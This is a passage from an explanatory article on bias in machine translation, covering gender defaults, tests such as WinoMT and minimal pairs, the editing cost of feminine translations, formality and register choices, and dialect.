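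*Lost in Literalism*, a 2025 paper, attributes LLMs' literal translations to how the models are trained rather than to a weak grasp of the target language. After LLMs have learned from natural text, their developers train them further on example translations, some of which are stiff and literal. When the researchers polished the examples or removed the unnatural ones, the models' translations became more natural. If this explanation is right, the models already had much of the ability to translate naturally, and training on translations had made them less likely to use it.

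### The perfect bilingual

A hypothetical translator has all the understanding that critics ask for. She grew up speaking English and German, has practiced medicine in both languages, and never misses an idiom. She is asked for one German translation of "I am your new doctor", but she doesn't know who wrote the sentence or who will read it.

She sees immediately that the sentence has six German translations, and her experience helps her choose the level of formality. But a man and a woman would have written exactly the same five words, so her translation can't depend on which of them did. If she uses either *Arzt* or *Ärztin*, then

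P(right, if the writer is a man) + P(right, if the writer is a woman) = 1

No amount of understanding can raise the sum, because the limit comes from the slip of paper and not from her.

Understanding does settle Bar-Hillel's example of the box in the pen. His sentence is strictly ambiguous too, and he conceded that the passage might come from a fairy tale or a dream, but people almost never write about toy boxes inside writing pens, so a reader who knows the world can be nearly certain that the pen is a playpen. The bilingual's knowledge of the world doesn't settle the doctor's gender, because doctors are men about as often as women. She could guess the gender of a secretary or a miner more accurately, but she would be following the stereotype.

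She could ask who wrote the note, but a translator doesn't need her understanding of German to ask. Fairslator detects the same ambiguity with hand-written rules.

Native-level understanding may even add to the bias. Native German speakers learn to call a doctor of unknown sex *Arzt*, the masculine form. To someone who grew up with that convention, *Arzt* can sound neutral, while the feminine *Ärztin* can sound like a deliberate statement that the doctor is a woman. A machine that learned German as these speakers use it would also learn to default to the masculine.

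### What human translators do

Professional translators are close enough to perfect bilinguals to test the second premise. Russian past-tense verbs show the speaker's gender, so the "bought" in "I bought this" is *kupil* if a man wrote the review and *kupila* if a woman did. In 2024 Maja Popović and Ekaterina Lapshinova-Koltunski compared translations of Amazon reviews by professionals, students, machine translation systems and ChatGPT. Both the people and the machines translated most of the reviews as if men had written them, and the translators' own gender made no difference to their choice. In a 2025 WMT test, most systems also used masculine forms more often than feminine ones for the writers of 1,000 reviews translated into Russian and Serbian.

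The comparison has limits. We don't know who wrote the reviews, so we can't tell how far the translations departed from the real mix of men and women. The translators also had to work from short, anonymous texts, as machines normally do, whereas a professional translating a doctor's biography can usually look up the doctor. Still, the translators had an excellent command of the target language and added gender in the same direction as the machines, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that only a lack of understanding produces this pattern.

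Explicit instructions seem to help more. In *Did I (she) or I (he) buy this?*, Popović, Lapshinova-Koltunski and Göldner instructed three LLMs not to specify the reviewer's gender. A Russian translation can do this by giving both endings, as in *kupil(a)*. The instruction reduced the bias but had side effects.

People also sometimes miss cues they understand. In the model French translations in his list, Davis himself uses the masculine *le fleuriste* for a florist in "her shop" and the masculine adjective *forts* for two women, the doctor and her sister. These look like slips, and few readers would conclude that Davis doesn't know what "her" means.

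Editing times give a rough idea of how much bias better understanding could remove. In *What the Harm?*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) had professionals correct Google Translate's Italian, once for a woman and once for a man. The feminine version took 36% longer than the masculine when the English revealed the person's gender, and 178% longer in a different set of sentences where it didn't. A translation system that used every gender cue would close the first gap but might not narrow the second.

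Better understanding should therefore also restore the distinction between his towels and hers in Hofstadter's example, make Davis's pregnant cat female and give the Mexican reader a better image than rubber ducks. But it won't reveal who wrote an anonymous review. GPT-5 can draw on far more knowledge of the world than Google Translate could in 2018, yet in tests by Murillo and colleagues it still made too many workers men when translating from Basque.

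## Gender errors when the text says who is meant, and what they cost users

When the text indicates a person's gender, as in "The doctor took off her coat", a German translator doesn't have to guess it, whatever share of doctors are women. The translation can therefore be judged on accuracy alone. A system is biased by that standard if its errors lean one way, for example if it translates far more women as men than men as women.

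Jang and colleagues list six kinds of cue that reveal a person's gender: pronouns, family words such as "aunt", pairs such as "waiter" and "waitress", titles, grammatical agreement, and words that mark the speaker's own gender, such as the Japanese *boku*, a word for "I" that mostly men use. Some cues are much easier to use than others. Měchura's article for Slator calls "She is our new doctor" safe, because "she" is enough to lead any well-trained translator to *Ärztin*, the German word for a female doctor. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her", the system also has to work out whether "her" refers to the doctor or the nurse.

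### The WinoMT test

*Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) introduced the WinoMT test, which consists of sentences of this harder kind. The test combines two existing collections, Winogender and WinoBias, which were made to test whether programs can identify whom an English pronoun refers to. The pronoun refers to a man in 1,826 of the 3,888 sentences, a woman in 1,822 and a person of unspecified gender in 240. The gendered sentences are split evenly between jobs that fit the gender stereotype and jobs that go against it.

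Scoring is automatic. For the doctor and the nurse, it works like this:

1. The system translates the sentence into Spanish. Suppose the output begins "El doctor le pidió a la enfermera que le ayudara".
2. An alignment program pairs the English words with their Spanish counterparts, so "the doctor" goes with *el doctor*.
3. A grammar tool reads the gender of *el doctor*, which is masculine.
4. The label for this sentence is "female", so the translation counts as an error. A correct one would have *la doctora*.

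The nurse's gender in the translation doesn't affect the score, because the English sentence doesn't specify it. A Spanish reader would have no reason to suspect an error, since *le* can mean "him" or "her" and the wrong translation is an ordinary sentence about a male doctor.

The main score is accuracy, the share of sentences with the right gender. A second score, the gender gap, uses a measure called F1:

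F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For women, recall is the share of women whom the system translated with feminine forms, and precision is the share of its feminine forms that referred to women. The gender gap is the masculine F1 minus the feminine F1. A third score, the stereotype gap, compares stereotypical jobs with the others. The paper also defines this gap using F1, but Kappl (2025) points out in *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* that the code released with the test subtracts accuracies instead.

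The first results were poor. In 2019 Google Translate got the gender right in 63.6% of the sentences in French, 53.1% in Spanish, 39.6% in Italian and 37.7% in Russian. The best result across the study's six systems and eight target languages was 74.1%, by Microsoft Translator in German. All six systems did better when the person fitted the stereotype.

Stanovsky and colleagues also tried putting "pretty" before the women's job titles and "handsome" before the men's. In "The janitor does not like the baker because she always messes up the kitchen", Google Translate had made the baker a man, *el panadero*, but it translated "the pretty baker" as *la panadera bonita*. Over the whole test, the adjectives raised Google Translate's accuracy from 53.1% to 63.5% in Spanish and from 37.7% to 48.9% in Russian. So the system could produce many of the feminine forms it had missed, but it responded more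 readily to a stereotyped adjective next to the noun than to a pronoun several words later.

Low scores on WinoMT can overstate how often a system gets gender wrong. A system that made everyone masculine would be right about 1,826 of the 3,888 people, or 47%. Google Translate scored below that in Italian and Russian, probably in part because the scoring program also counts a translation as an error if it can't find a gender in it. For example, the French and Italian article *l'* is the same for men and women, and Hebrew spells the male and female words for "baker" identically. Still, native speakers who checked samples from every system and language agreed with the program 87% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (90%).

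The test sentences are artificial, follow a few patterns and cover little besides job titles, so a developer could train a system to pass without improving it much elsewhere. Saunders and Byrne did roughly that for German with 388 handmade sentences. A perfect score isn't a sensible target, since people agree only about 95% of the time on whom the pronoun refers to.

### Changing only the pronoun

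A correct answer on WinoMT doesn't prove that the system used the pronoun. A system that translates every librarian as a woman will be right whenever the librarian is "she". Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, therefore scored the sentences in minimal pairs, which differ only in the pronoun. One pair is "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books" and the same sentence with "he". The pair counts as correct only if the Italian translation has *la bibliotecaria* for "she" and *il bibliotecario* for "he".

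This is much harder to pass by luck. Suppose a system ignores the pronoun and writes the masculine with probability q each time. Its chance of getting both sentences right is

q × (1 − q)

which is never more than 25%, the result for a coin toss. If it always uses the same gender for a given job, it gets half the sentences right and none of the pairs.

*Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, a 2026 follow-up, applied the test to three LLMs that have the same size and design but differ in their training. Llama 2 is a general model. TowerBase is Llama 2 with further training on parallel text and text in single languages. TowerInstruct is TowerBase after instruction tuning on translation tasks. The follow-up also introduced Prior Bias, a measure of a model's default gender. The researchers replaced "he" and "she" in WinoMT with "they" and counted how many of the gendered translations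 were masculine.

The table gives the results for Italian, along with those Manna and colleagues had reported for three older encoder-decoder systems. They did not measure Prior Bias for the older systems.

| System | Men correct | Women correct | All sentences correct | Pairs correct | Masculine without a cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 80.8% | 23.3% | 48.9% | 13.1% | 85.3% |
| TowerBase | 78.4% | 22.6% | 47.4% | 12.3% | 85.6% |
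| TowerInstruct | 72.9% | 52.0% | 58.6% | 36.7% | 75.2% |
| OPUS-MT | 70.1% | 20.6% | 42.6% | 6.1% | – |
| NLLB-200 | 79.6% | 41.8% | 57.0% | 30.2% | – |
| mBART | 83.2% | 46.5% | 60.9% | 38.5% | – |

Ordinary accuracy overstates how well all six systems use pronouns. TowerInstruct got the gender right for 58.6% of the people, but it got both halves right in only 36.7% of the pairs. Llama 2 got about half as many pairs right as random guessing would, because it tended to use one gender for each job.

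In another respect, the overall figures are slightly too harsh. They appear to include all 240 sentences with a person of unspecified gender as errors, so a system that never uses neutral wording could score at most 93.8%. Without those sentences, TowerInstruct's accuracy would be 62.5%.

Instruction tuning raised accuracy for women by 29 points between TowerBase and TowerInstruct, while accuracy for men fell by between five and six. Accuracy rose most for women in typically male jobs, from 8.4% to 40.9%. A weaker masculine default could explain some of this, since it would help women and hurt men, but it can't explain the results on the pairs. A system that chose gender at random for each sentence, with TowerInstruct's rate of 75.2% masculine, would get about 19% of the pairs right. TowerInstruct got roughly twice that, so it must have been using the pronouns more.

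The kinds of jobs in the correct pairs also differed between models. For Llama 2 and TowerBase, about three-quarters of those pairs involved typically female jobs. These models could use the masculine form for a librarian when the text said "he", but they seldom used the feminine form for a typically male job when the text said "she", and never produced *la meccanica* for a woman mechanic. TowerInstruct's correct pairs were split almost evenly between typically male and typically female jobs.

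The comparison doesn't show which part of the instruction tuning helped. It also doesn't show that LLMs are better in general, since mBART, an older and much smaller model, did slightly better than TowerInstruct on the pairs.

The researchers looked inside the models by measuring attention, the weight a model gave to "she" while writing the Italian job title of the person "she" referred to. They did this for pairs the model had translated correctly. Each layer has 32 attention heads, which assign these weights separately. In one head in layer 15, the average weight was 0.11 in Llama 2, 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct. It was at most 0.04 while the models wrote the other person's job title.

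Most of the increase in attention therefore came with TowerBase, which was no more accurate than Llama 2. Accuracy improved only with TowerInstruct. The researchers suggest that the extra translation training made the model better at picking up the pronoun, and instruction tuning then made it use the pronoun in the output. This fits the numbers, but the evidence is only a correlation, because an attention head can give a word a lot of weight without determining the translation. A better test would be to switch off that head and see whether *la bibliotecaria* turns into *il bibliotecario*.

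All three LLMs have seven billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so they are small and old by the standards of late 2026. The scoring program also found no gender in 9% to 13% of their translations. Even if all of these were correct, TowerInstruct's overall accuracy would be only 71.4%.

### Nouns that already show the gender

A system can fail on WinoMT because it links the pronoun to the wrong person. Translating from German removes this difficulty because the noun itself usually shows the gender. *Die Managerin* is a female manager, regardless of the rest of the sentence. Kappl adapted 288 of the WinoMT sentences into German, half about women and half about men, and had six systems translate them into seven languages. In one example, Google Translate turned *die Managerin* into the Spanish *el gerente*, a male manager.

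| System | Spanish | French | Italian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 66.8% | 64.2% | 52.0% | 42.7% |
| Microsoft Translator | 62.0% | 69.2% | 51.8% | 46.4% |
| Amazon Translate | 72.7% | 68.0% | 58.9% | 47.3% |
| DeepL | 83.1% | 83.3% | 61.9% | 42.3% |
| SYSTRAN | 94.1% | 80.6% | 70.9% | 37.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.8% | 89.4% | 75.5% | 55.4% |

GPT-4o-mini, the only LLM in the test, was the most accurate in all seven languages. In Spanish, it got the gender right for all but 12 of the 288 people. Its gender gap averaged 2.4 points, compared with 11.9 across all six systems. SYSTRAN, which combines grammar rules with statistics, nearly matched GPT-4o-mini in Spanish but had the lowest score of all in Russian.

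Kappl suggests that GPT-4o-mini did worse in Russian because OpenAI doesn't offer its models in Russia and so gets less Russian data from users. A simpler explanation for at least some of the errors is that many Russian job titles, such as *vrach* ("doctor"), are grammatically masculine even when they refer to a woman, so a test that reads gender from the noun would mark a correct translation as wrong. Kappl also had more translations with no detectable gender than earlier studies did, so the true accuracies are probably higher throughout the table.

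A system can lose a gender that is written into the noun, probably by translating through English, where *Managerin* becomes plain "manager". In an experiment reposted by the AI Incident Database, a journalist examined 440 Google translations of job titles between German, Italian, Polish, Spanish and French. Google Translate regularly changed people's gender when it didn't fit the stereotype, which Google blamed on English. The article's opening example is less convincing than *die Managerin*. Google Translate turned "Vier Historikerinnen und Historiker", four historians of both sexes, into *cuatro historiadores*. The journalist reads this as four men, but Spanish also uses the masculine plural for mixed groups.

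The same route could explain why DeepL and Google Translate turned a sexy male dancer into a woman when translating between Italian and German in 2024, since "a sexy dancer" in English could be a man or a woman. The outputs can't confirm this, but the error shows that a stereotype can also override an explicit cue that someone is a man. Making all of a system's output more feminine would correct *el gerente*, but it would leave the dancer mistranslated or turn more men like him into women.

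### Errors in ordinary speech

WinoMT's sentences are unusually difficult, since each has two people, two jobs and one pronoun. *ConGA* used English sentences from TED talks instead. A linguist marked the gender of each person in the English and every word that showed gender in the Italian translations, which came from TowerInstruct and mBART. When both languages showed a person's gender, the results were:

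| Result | TowerInstruct | mBART |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine in both | 173 | 165 |
| Feminine in both | 104 | 88 |
| Feminine made masculine | 8 | 25 |
| Masculine made feminine | 0 | 2 |

TowerInstruct gave the wrong gender in 8 of 112 cases involving women, or 7%, and mBART in 25 of 113, or 22%. On WinoMT, the figures were 48% and more than half. The gap is partly due to scoring, since WinoMT counts translations without a detectable gender as errors, while the 7% and 22% exclude them. The rest is probably because the sentences were easier than WinoMT's. In both tests, the systems misgendered women much more often than men.

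*ConGA* also reports that TowerInstruct reproduced only 35.4% of the feminine references in the English. This figure overstates how often the model misgenders people, because the English count includes every "she" and "we", and Italian often correctly leaves such pronouns out, which doesn't misgender anyone.

Sometimes the systems got the gender right for one word and wrong for another in the same sentence. One speaker said that many of the women she worked with had to leave "once they got married, because the husbands wouldn't let them work". Both systems translated "married" as the feminine *sposate* but "them" as the masculine *li*, although both words refer to the women.

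Murillo and colleagues also tested their newer models on translation into Basque, which has no grammatical gender. They wrote masculine and feminine versions of 363 Spanish and 155 English sentences, changing names where necessary, and compared the quality of the translations. This test can show whether a text about a woman gets a worse translation, but not how many people are misgendered.

For most of the 15 systems, translation quality did not differ significantly between the feminine and masculine versions. On a 100-point scale of similarity to a human translation, GPT-5 scored 0.36 points higher for the feminine versions from Spanish and 0.25 higher for those from English, both well within chance. Claude Sonnet 4 scored about one point higher for the feminine versions from English, a statistically significant difference. Across all systems, both source languages and two quality measures,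 five of the 60 comparisons passed the usual 5% threshold, and chance alone would produce about three. Of the five, three favored the masculine versions and two the feminine.

That is encouraging, but the measures count matching characters and edits, so a one-word error, such as translating "female researchers" into Basque as just "researchers", would barely change the score.

### Have the newest models solved it?

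Gender errors despite clear cues have become less common, at least into some languages. In 2019, the four commercial systems got the gender of between 46% and 59% of people right when translating from English into Spanish. In Kappl's test, systems translating from German into Spanish got between 62% and 96% right. The tests differ, and German nouns are easier cues than English pronouns, which could account for all of Google Translate's improvement from 53.1% to 66.8%. GPT-4o-mini's 95.8% is hard to explain by easier cues, since the other systems had the same German nouns.

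Other evidence about ChatGPT is mixed. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models* (2024) examined 50 of ChatGPT's Italian translations by hand and found two with a gender error. A female classmate became *compagno* (a male classmate), and a girl became *figlio* (son). In March 2025, Manna and colleagues had ChatGPT translate an English sentence about a housekeeper who "helped clean the room" and was referred to as "he". ChatGPT used the feminine *la governante*. It made the same mistake with another male housekeeper in September 2025, and it translated a farmer referred to as "she" with the masculine *il contadino*. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how often it occurs.

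None of these tests includes the strongest models of 2026. *ConGA*, the Basque study and the minimal-pair test of LLMs all appeared that year, but the newest models they tested date from 2025. A 2026 model would probably do at least as well as GPT-4o-mini on nouns like *Managerin*, because today's models are much better at translation overall. It is less certain that it would translate nearly all of the pronoun pairs correctly. Checking would take only about 3,200 short translations.

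A developer could remove almost every error described in this section and still have a system that usually uses the masculine when the text gives no gender cue. *GENDEROUS* (Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems, 2025) found that GPT-4o, a larger relative of GPT-4o-mini, used the masculine in about 77% of its Greek, German and Spanish translations when the English gave no cue.

### The extra work of a correct feminine translation

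Accuracy scores don't show how much trouble an error causes. *What the Harm?* (Savoldi et al., 2024) measured this by timing 88 people as they corrected Google Translate's output to refer to a woman or to a man. Seventy-four were professional translators, and 14 were Italian high-school students with upper-intermediate English.

Each person corrected about 30 sentences, half for each gender, and nobody corrected the same sentence for both. Some participants started with the feminine and some with the masculine. Slow or tired participants therefore affected the results for both genders about equally. Participants had instructions to make only essential corrections, and the editing software recorded their changes and the time they took.

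The study used six samples of 250 sentences. The English text specified the gender in only one sample, which used sentences from Wikipedia biographies in versions such as "She was appointed Archdeacon of Lismore" and "He was appointed Archdeacon of Lismore". In the other five, the participants knew the gender from their instructions, but the text given to Google Translate did not specify it.

| Sample, translated from English | Time, feminine | Time, masculine | Sentences changed, feminine | Sentences changed, masculine |
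|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies with a gender cue, Italian | 2 h 58 min | 2 h 11 min | 142 | 83 |
| Talks in the first person, no cue, Italian | 2 h 33 min | 1 h 27 min | 226 | 58 |
| Biographies without a cue, Italian | 2 h 38 min | 57 min | 243 | 70 |
| Biographies without a cue, Spanish | 2 h 13 min | 1 h 13 min | 242 | 93 |
| Biographies without a cue, German | 2 h 12 min | 30 min | 228 | 40 |
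| Biographies without a cue, Italian, students | 2 h 8 min | 29 min | 242 | 38 |

When the English indicated the person's gender, the feminine versions took 47 minutes longer in total than the masculine ones, or about 11 seconds per sentence, and needed 58% more editing. Participants changed 59 more feminine sentences than masculine ones. If both versions needed about the same number of corrections unrelated to gender, Google Translate got a woman's gender wrong at least once in roughly a quarter of the sentences, although the English said "she". Each sentence needed four or five gendered words in Italian, so there were many chances for a mistake.

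When the source text gave no gender cue, the translation defaulted to the masculine, so editors producing masculine versions avoided most of the work. On average across all six samples, the feminine versions took a little over twice as long as the masculine ones and needed about three times as much editing. The students corrected almost nothing except gender, so they worked faster than the professionals, and their results come closest to isolating the effect of gender.

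Savoldi and colleagues then estimated what a client would pay a professional for this work, using typical prices for Italian. The base price is €0.09 per English word. Translators who correct machine output get 35% of that if they make fewer than 10 edits per 100 words, and 40% if they make between 10 and 20. Averaged over the three samples that professionals corrected in Italian, the feminine versions needed 10.9 edits per 100 words and the masculine 4.6. For a text of 5,629 words, the prices are

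- feminine: 5,629 × €0.09 × 40% = €202.63
- masculine: 5,629 × €0.09 × 35% = €177.30

so the client pays 14% more for the feminine version. If the translator charges a fixed 35% regardless of the number of edits, both versions cost €177.30 and the translator does the extra work for nothing.

The €25 difference depends heavily on where the price steps fall, and would disappear at 9.9 edits per 100 words instead of 10.9. There is no price difference for the biographies with a cue, because the feminine versions needed 8.2 edits and the masculine 5.2, which both fall in the cheapest band. At these prices, translators therefore get no extra pay for the extra work of fixing errors that could have been avoided by using the cue in the text.

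The design gives good evidence that Google Translate's output caused the extra work, since the people and tasks were otherwise comparable. The exact amount of extra time is less reliable. The researchers counted zero time for sentences that participants left unchanged, even though participants still had to read them. This exaggerates the difference, because participants left many more masculine sentences unchanged. If reading a sentence and its translation takes ten seconds, the 59 extra unchanged sentences account for about ten of the 47 minutes. The number of edits isn't affected.

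The researchers also chose only sentences that refer to someone's gender. That suits a biography or a CV, but a page of assembly instructions would show almost no difference. They tested one system, before Google moved its translation service to Gemini. A translator that followed gender cues as well as GPT-4o-mini did into Spanish would leave much less to correct. They did not study who uses Google Translate for texts about themselves. The extra correction work falls to anyone who needs feminine forms, including a man translating his mother's biography.

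Developers can't easily estimate this extra work from standard scores. Savoldi and colleagues used BLEU to compare the feminine and masculine versions of each sentence. The difference in BLEU correlated only weakly with the difference in edits (−0.19) and in time (−0.18), so a small difference in BLEU can come with a large difference in work.

The participants also knew exactly which gender the text should have, and they could read the translation. A woman who doesn't know Italian can't spend an extra 11 seconds per sentence correcting her biography, so she will send it out with the errors still in it.

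## Bias in register and style

Register is the level of formality, politeness and social style of a text. A translation can get everyone's gender right and still sound rude because its register is wrong.

### "Where are you?" in German and Japanese

Měchura points out that English once had a casual *thou* alongside a polite *you*. Modern English has only "you", which leaves open the choice between French *tu* and *vous*, German *du* and *Sie*, and Irish *tú* and *sibh*. French speakers also use *vous* for any group, even friends, while the two Irish words differ only in number. Japanese speakers usually leave out "you" and show politeness mainly in the verb.

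| Translation of "Where are you?" | Whom it suits |
|---|---|
| German: Wo bist du? | One friend, relative or child |
| German: Wo seid ihr? | Several friends, relatives or children |
| German: Wo sind Sie? | One or more strangers or clients |
| Japanese: Doko ni iru no? | Friends or family |
| Japanese: Doko ni imasu ka? | Colleagues or strangers |
| Japanese: Dochira ni irasshaimasu ka? | Customers or superiors |

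When a question is addressed to "you", a translator into German needs to know whether it is for one friend or several. A translator into Japanese needs to know instead whether the listener is owed special respect. Korean also marks politeness on the verb, with levels that include the casual *hae*, the everyday polite *haeyo* and the formal *hapsyo*.

Sometimes the English shows which form of "you" to use. Měchura notes that "Where are you, Sir?" calls for the formal version and that "You are all here" must be plural. Without such a cue, a translator may be too casual and seem disrespectful, or too formal and seem distant. Because of the singular default Měchura observed in 2022, a coach's text to a late team, "Where are you?", would seem to be about one missing player when translated into Irish.

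### Which level systems choose

*CoCoA-MT* (Nădejde, Currey and colleagues, 2022) is a test of formality built from English chats, phone conversations and simulated customer-support calls, with 600 sentences for each of six languages. Professional translators wrote a formal version of each sentence, then changed only what was necessary to make it informal, and marked the words that showed the difference. In German, "Could you provide your first name please?" became "Könnten Sie bitte Ihren Vornamen angeben?" in the formal version and "Könntest du bitte deinen Vornamen angeben?" in the informal one.

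Translators labeled the output of two unnamed commercial systems on 300 of the sentences. The remaining outputs were neutral, inconsistent or missing a necessary marker.

| Target language | System A, formal | System A, informal | System B, formal | System B, informal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 46% | 46% | 50% | 40% |
| Spanish | 27% | 67% | 28% | 66% |
| French | 69% | 25% | 73% | 19% |
| Hindi | 82% | 3% | 88% | 5% |
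| Italian | 4% | 75% | 1% | 93% |
| Japanese | 29% | 42% | 74% | 2% |

Some of these differences may reflect real habits, since speakers of some languages move to casual address sooner than speakers of others. Such habits can't explain the Japanese results, because the two systems used very different levels of formality in the same language. At least a fifth of the Japanese outputs were also classified as having inconsistent or missing markers. A sentence that starts politely and ends casually is wrong whichever level the user wanted.

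Nădejde and colleagues then fine-tuned their own systems on 400 English sentences per language, or 1,000 for Japanese, each with a formal and an informal translation and a label. On chats and phone conversations, the systems produced the requested level of formality 82% of the time. They did worse on customer-support calls, which were not in the training examples. On those calls, they produced formal language 91% of the time when it was requested, but informal language only 54% of the time, and only 13% for French.

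Careful labeling mattered more than the number of sentences. Accuracy for German was 80% with the 400 hand-labeled sentences and 58% with 4,000 sentences labeled by simple rules, compared with 50% by chance. The largest improvement was in Italian. In a separate set of customer-service dialogues, human judges rated under 1% of the original system's translations as formal, and 93% after fine-tuning.

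Correcting a system's formality with carelessly chosen examples could make its gender errors worse, though. When all the Spanish training examples used masculine forms, the system's F1 score for women on WinoMT fell from 51.2 to 47.9. With feminine examples, it rose to 53.1, and the score for men stayed at 68.0.

### LLMs and the social situation

LLMs can adjust their formality to the kind of conversation without being asked. Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026), in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, ran the CoCoA-MT sentences through Gemma 3 27B, an open model from 2025. Among German outputs with a recognizable level of formality, 11% were formal for chats and 78% for customer support. The figures were 37% and 70% for Japanese, and 1% and 29% for Italian. The model evidently based its choice on the content of a single sentence, but its Italian was mostly informal even for customer support, where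 a company would normally want formal language.

The model followed explicit requests for formal or informal language 95% of the time, and it used the intended register 93% of the time when Merx and colleagues only described the situation. They first described the formal situation as an online forum where two people had just met, which produced formal German only 7% of the time, compared with 90% for Hindi and 72% for Japanese. They concluded that strangers online address each other casually in German but not in Hindi or Japanese, and that the model had learned this. They then replaced the forum with a professional conference, so the 93% comes from a description they chose after seeing the first results.

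These accuracy figures have two weaknesses. The CoCoA-MT score sets aside any translation it can't classify, and it could classify only 39% of the Japanese translations made with the situation descriptions. *Attribute-Controlled Translation with Preference Optimization* (Jauregi Unanue, Sadoughi and colleagues, 2026) also reports a stricter score that includes the unclassified translations. With 16 worked examples, Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, got 99% on the usual score but only 70% on the stricter one. The paper also criticizes the test for measuring formality mostly through pronouns. A German e-mail, for example, can use *Sie* throughout and still be brusque.

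Pronouns help even less in Japanese, where a polite e-mail depends on verb forms, apologies and indirect requests. An American might begin "Dear John", while a Japanese colleague would normally use the surname with *-san* or the more respectful *-sama*. Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, had GPT-4.5 translate five real workplace e-mails from American employees into Japanese. One prompt asked only for a translation, another added that the recipient was a Japanese colleague, and a third explained Japanese business etiquette. Fifty native speakers rated the tone. The tailored prompts could make the tone more suitable, but five e-mails are too few to show how often a plain request gets it wrong. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a Japanese–English translation test, describes overly casual Japanese and misplaced honorifics as frequent errors in systems without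 explicit controls.

A larger and more recent test covers Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Indonesian. Haznitrama and Oh (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, gave ten systems, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 Mini and Google Translate, 5,624 scenarios based on film and television subtitles in these languages. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote a checklist for each scenario, averaging 16 yes-or-no questions, and used it to judge the translations. Every system did best on meaning, worse on tone and purpose, and worst on social matters such as honorifics.

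In one example, an Indonesian speaker gently tells someone that they can't change the past. Google Translate's Korean translation was accurate but used the formal *hapsyo* ending *-seumnida*, and it met only two of 23 criteria because it sounded cold. The same translation scored in the top quarter on CometKiwi, a quality metric.

The systems translated better when they had background information. On a harder subset, seven of the systems met an average of 32% of the criteria for Korean with only the text and 36% with the scene as well. A structured brief about the purpose of the translation raised the average to 49%, and notes on the two languages and cultures raised it to 52%. The criteria cover meaning and tone as well as honorifics, so these averages don't measure how often the systems chose the wrong politeness level.

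Using an LLM as judge is a particular concern for Korean. *LoCar* (2026), a study of voice assistants in cars, found that LLM judges often confused *haeyo* with *hapsyo*. The judges' agreement with people on honorifics was 0.69, and it rose to 0.94 when a simple program checked the verb endings. Haznitrama and Oh compared their judge with human annotators, but a check of verb endings would make their honorific results more convincing.

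### Who the writer seems to be

Readers also form an impression of a writer's age and gender from word choice, even when the grammar indicates neither. Hovy, Bianchi and Fornaciari (2020), in *You Sound Just Like Your Father*, tested whether translation changes that impression. They used Google Translate, Bing and DeepL to translate about 400 customer reviews in each of five languages, written by almost equal numbers of women and men.

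For each language, they then trained a classifier, a program that here guesses a writer's gender from short sequences of letters, on about 5,000 other reviews by people of known gender. The table shows how many of the reviews the classifiers attributed to women.

| Translation | Original text | Google | Bing | DeepL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 48% | 37% | 35% | 35% |
| Italian to English | 47% | 37% | 43% | 36% |
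| Dutch to English | 49% | 47% | 47% | 44% |
| French to English | 47% | 49% | 48% | 49% |
| English to German | 49% | 59% | 58% | 58% |
| English to Dutch | 49% | 40% | 43% | 40% |

Hovy and colleagues conclude that translation makes writers sound more male. English translations also made writers sound older, mainly because the classifier attributed too many reviews to people in their fifties. With 400 reviews, chance typically moves a share by about 2.5 percentage points, so it can't explain the 13-point drop for German.

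The classifier might explain the apparent change in writers' gender, however. It scored only 0.62 to 0.66 for gender, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it was trained on reviews written in English, not on translations. If translated English has features that happen to be more common in men's reviews, the classifier will label it male regardless of how a human reader would judge it. The results for German fit this explanation, because writers seemed more male after translation into English but more female after translation into German. To test whether the translation or the classifier is responsible, researchers could run the same classifiers on human translations of the reviews, or ask people to guess the writers' gender.

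*Personalized Machine Translation* reports that "must" was more typical of men in European Parliament speeches originally given in English, but more typical of women in speeches translated into English from French, because the French women used *doit* and *doivent* more than the men did. A classifier trained on original English would mistakenly count "must" as evidence of a male speaker in the translations too.

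That study avoided this problem by training a separate classifier on each kind of text to tell men's speeches from women's. The results therefore show whether traces of gender survive translation, but not whether it makes writers sound more male. For the English speeches, the classifier was right 77% of the time. After translation into French, accuracy was 60% for a phrase-based machine translator and 56% for human translators, where guessing would give 50%. Heavy editing of the parliamentary record may have removed some traces. In TED talks, human translation preserved more of them than machine translation (74% against 71% accuracy).

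Training separate systems on men's and women's speech restored some of the difference and raised the figure for TED talks to 78%. But this can also impose a stereotype. When a male politician said *vraiment*, the ordinary system translated it as "really", while the system for men translated it as "exactly", a word more typical of men in English. The change makes the speaker easier to classify as a man by making him talk more like the average man.

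### Dialect

Dialect can reveal where a speaker comes from, and translation usually loses this information. In Irish English, "I'm after eating my dinner" means that the speaker has just eaten. The French *Je viens de dîner* has the same meaning but does not show that the speaker is Irish. This is the reverse of the problem with *hän*, because the source includes a detail that the target language has no ready way to express. A translator could use a regional form of French, such as that of Marseille, but the speaker would then sound as if he came from there rather than from Ireland.

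A system can also mistranslate dialect. In African American English, "She be working" means that she usually works. If a system treats this as a mistake for "She is working" and writes the Spanish *Está trabajando*, the translation loses the speaker's style, and readers will think she is at work now.

Arabic raises both problems on a larger scale. News and official documents are mostly in Modern Standard Arabic, while people speak regional varieties such as Egyptian and Moroccan. Formal written text is scarcer in these varieties, so systems have less to learn from, and Kreutzer and colleagues found that languages with less text tend to get worse translations. Translations into the spoken varieties are therefore probably worse, but a single score for "Arabic" would hide the difference. Haznitrama and Oh accept Egyptian or Moroccan output as Arabic and report one result for all of it. Arabic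 was the hardest of their four languages to translate into. Translations met 34% of the criteria on the harder scenarios, even with the fullest brief. Part of the reason may be that Standard Arabic can sound like a news bulletin in a conversation between friends.

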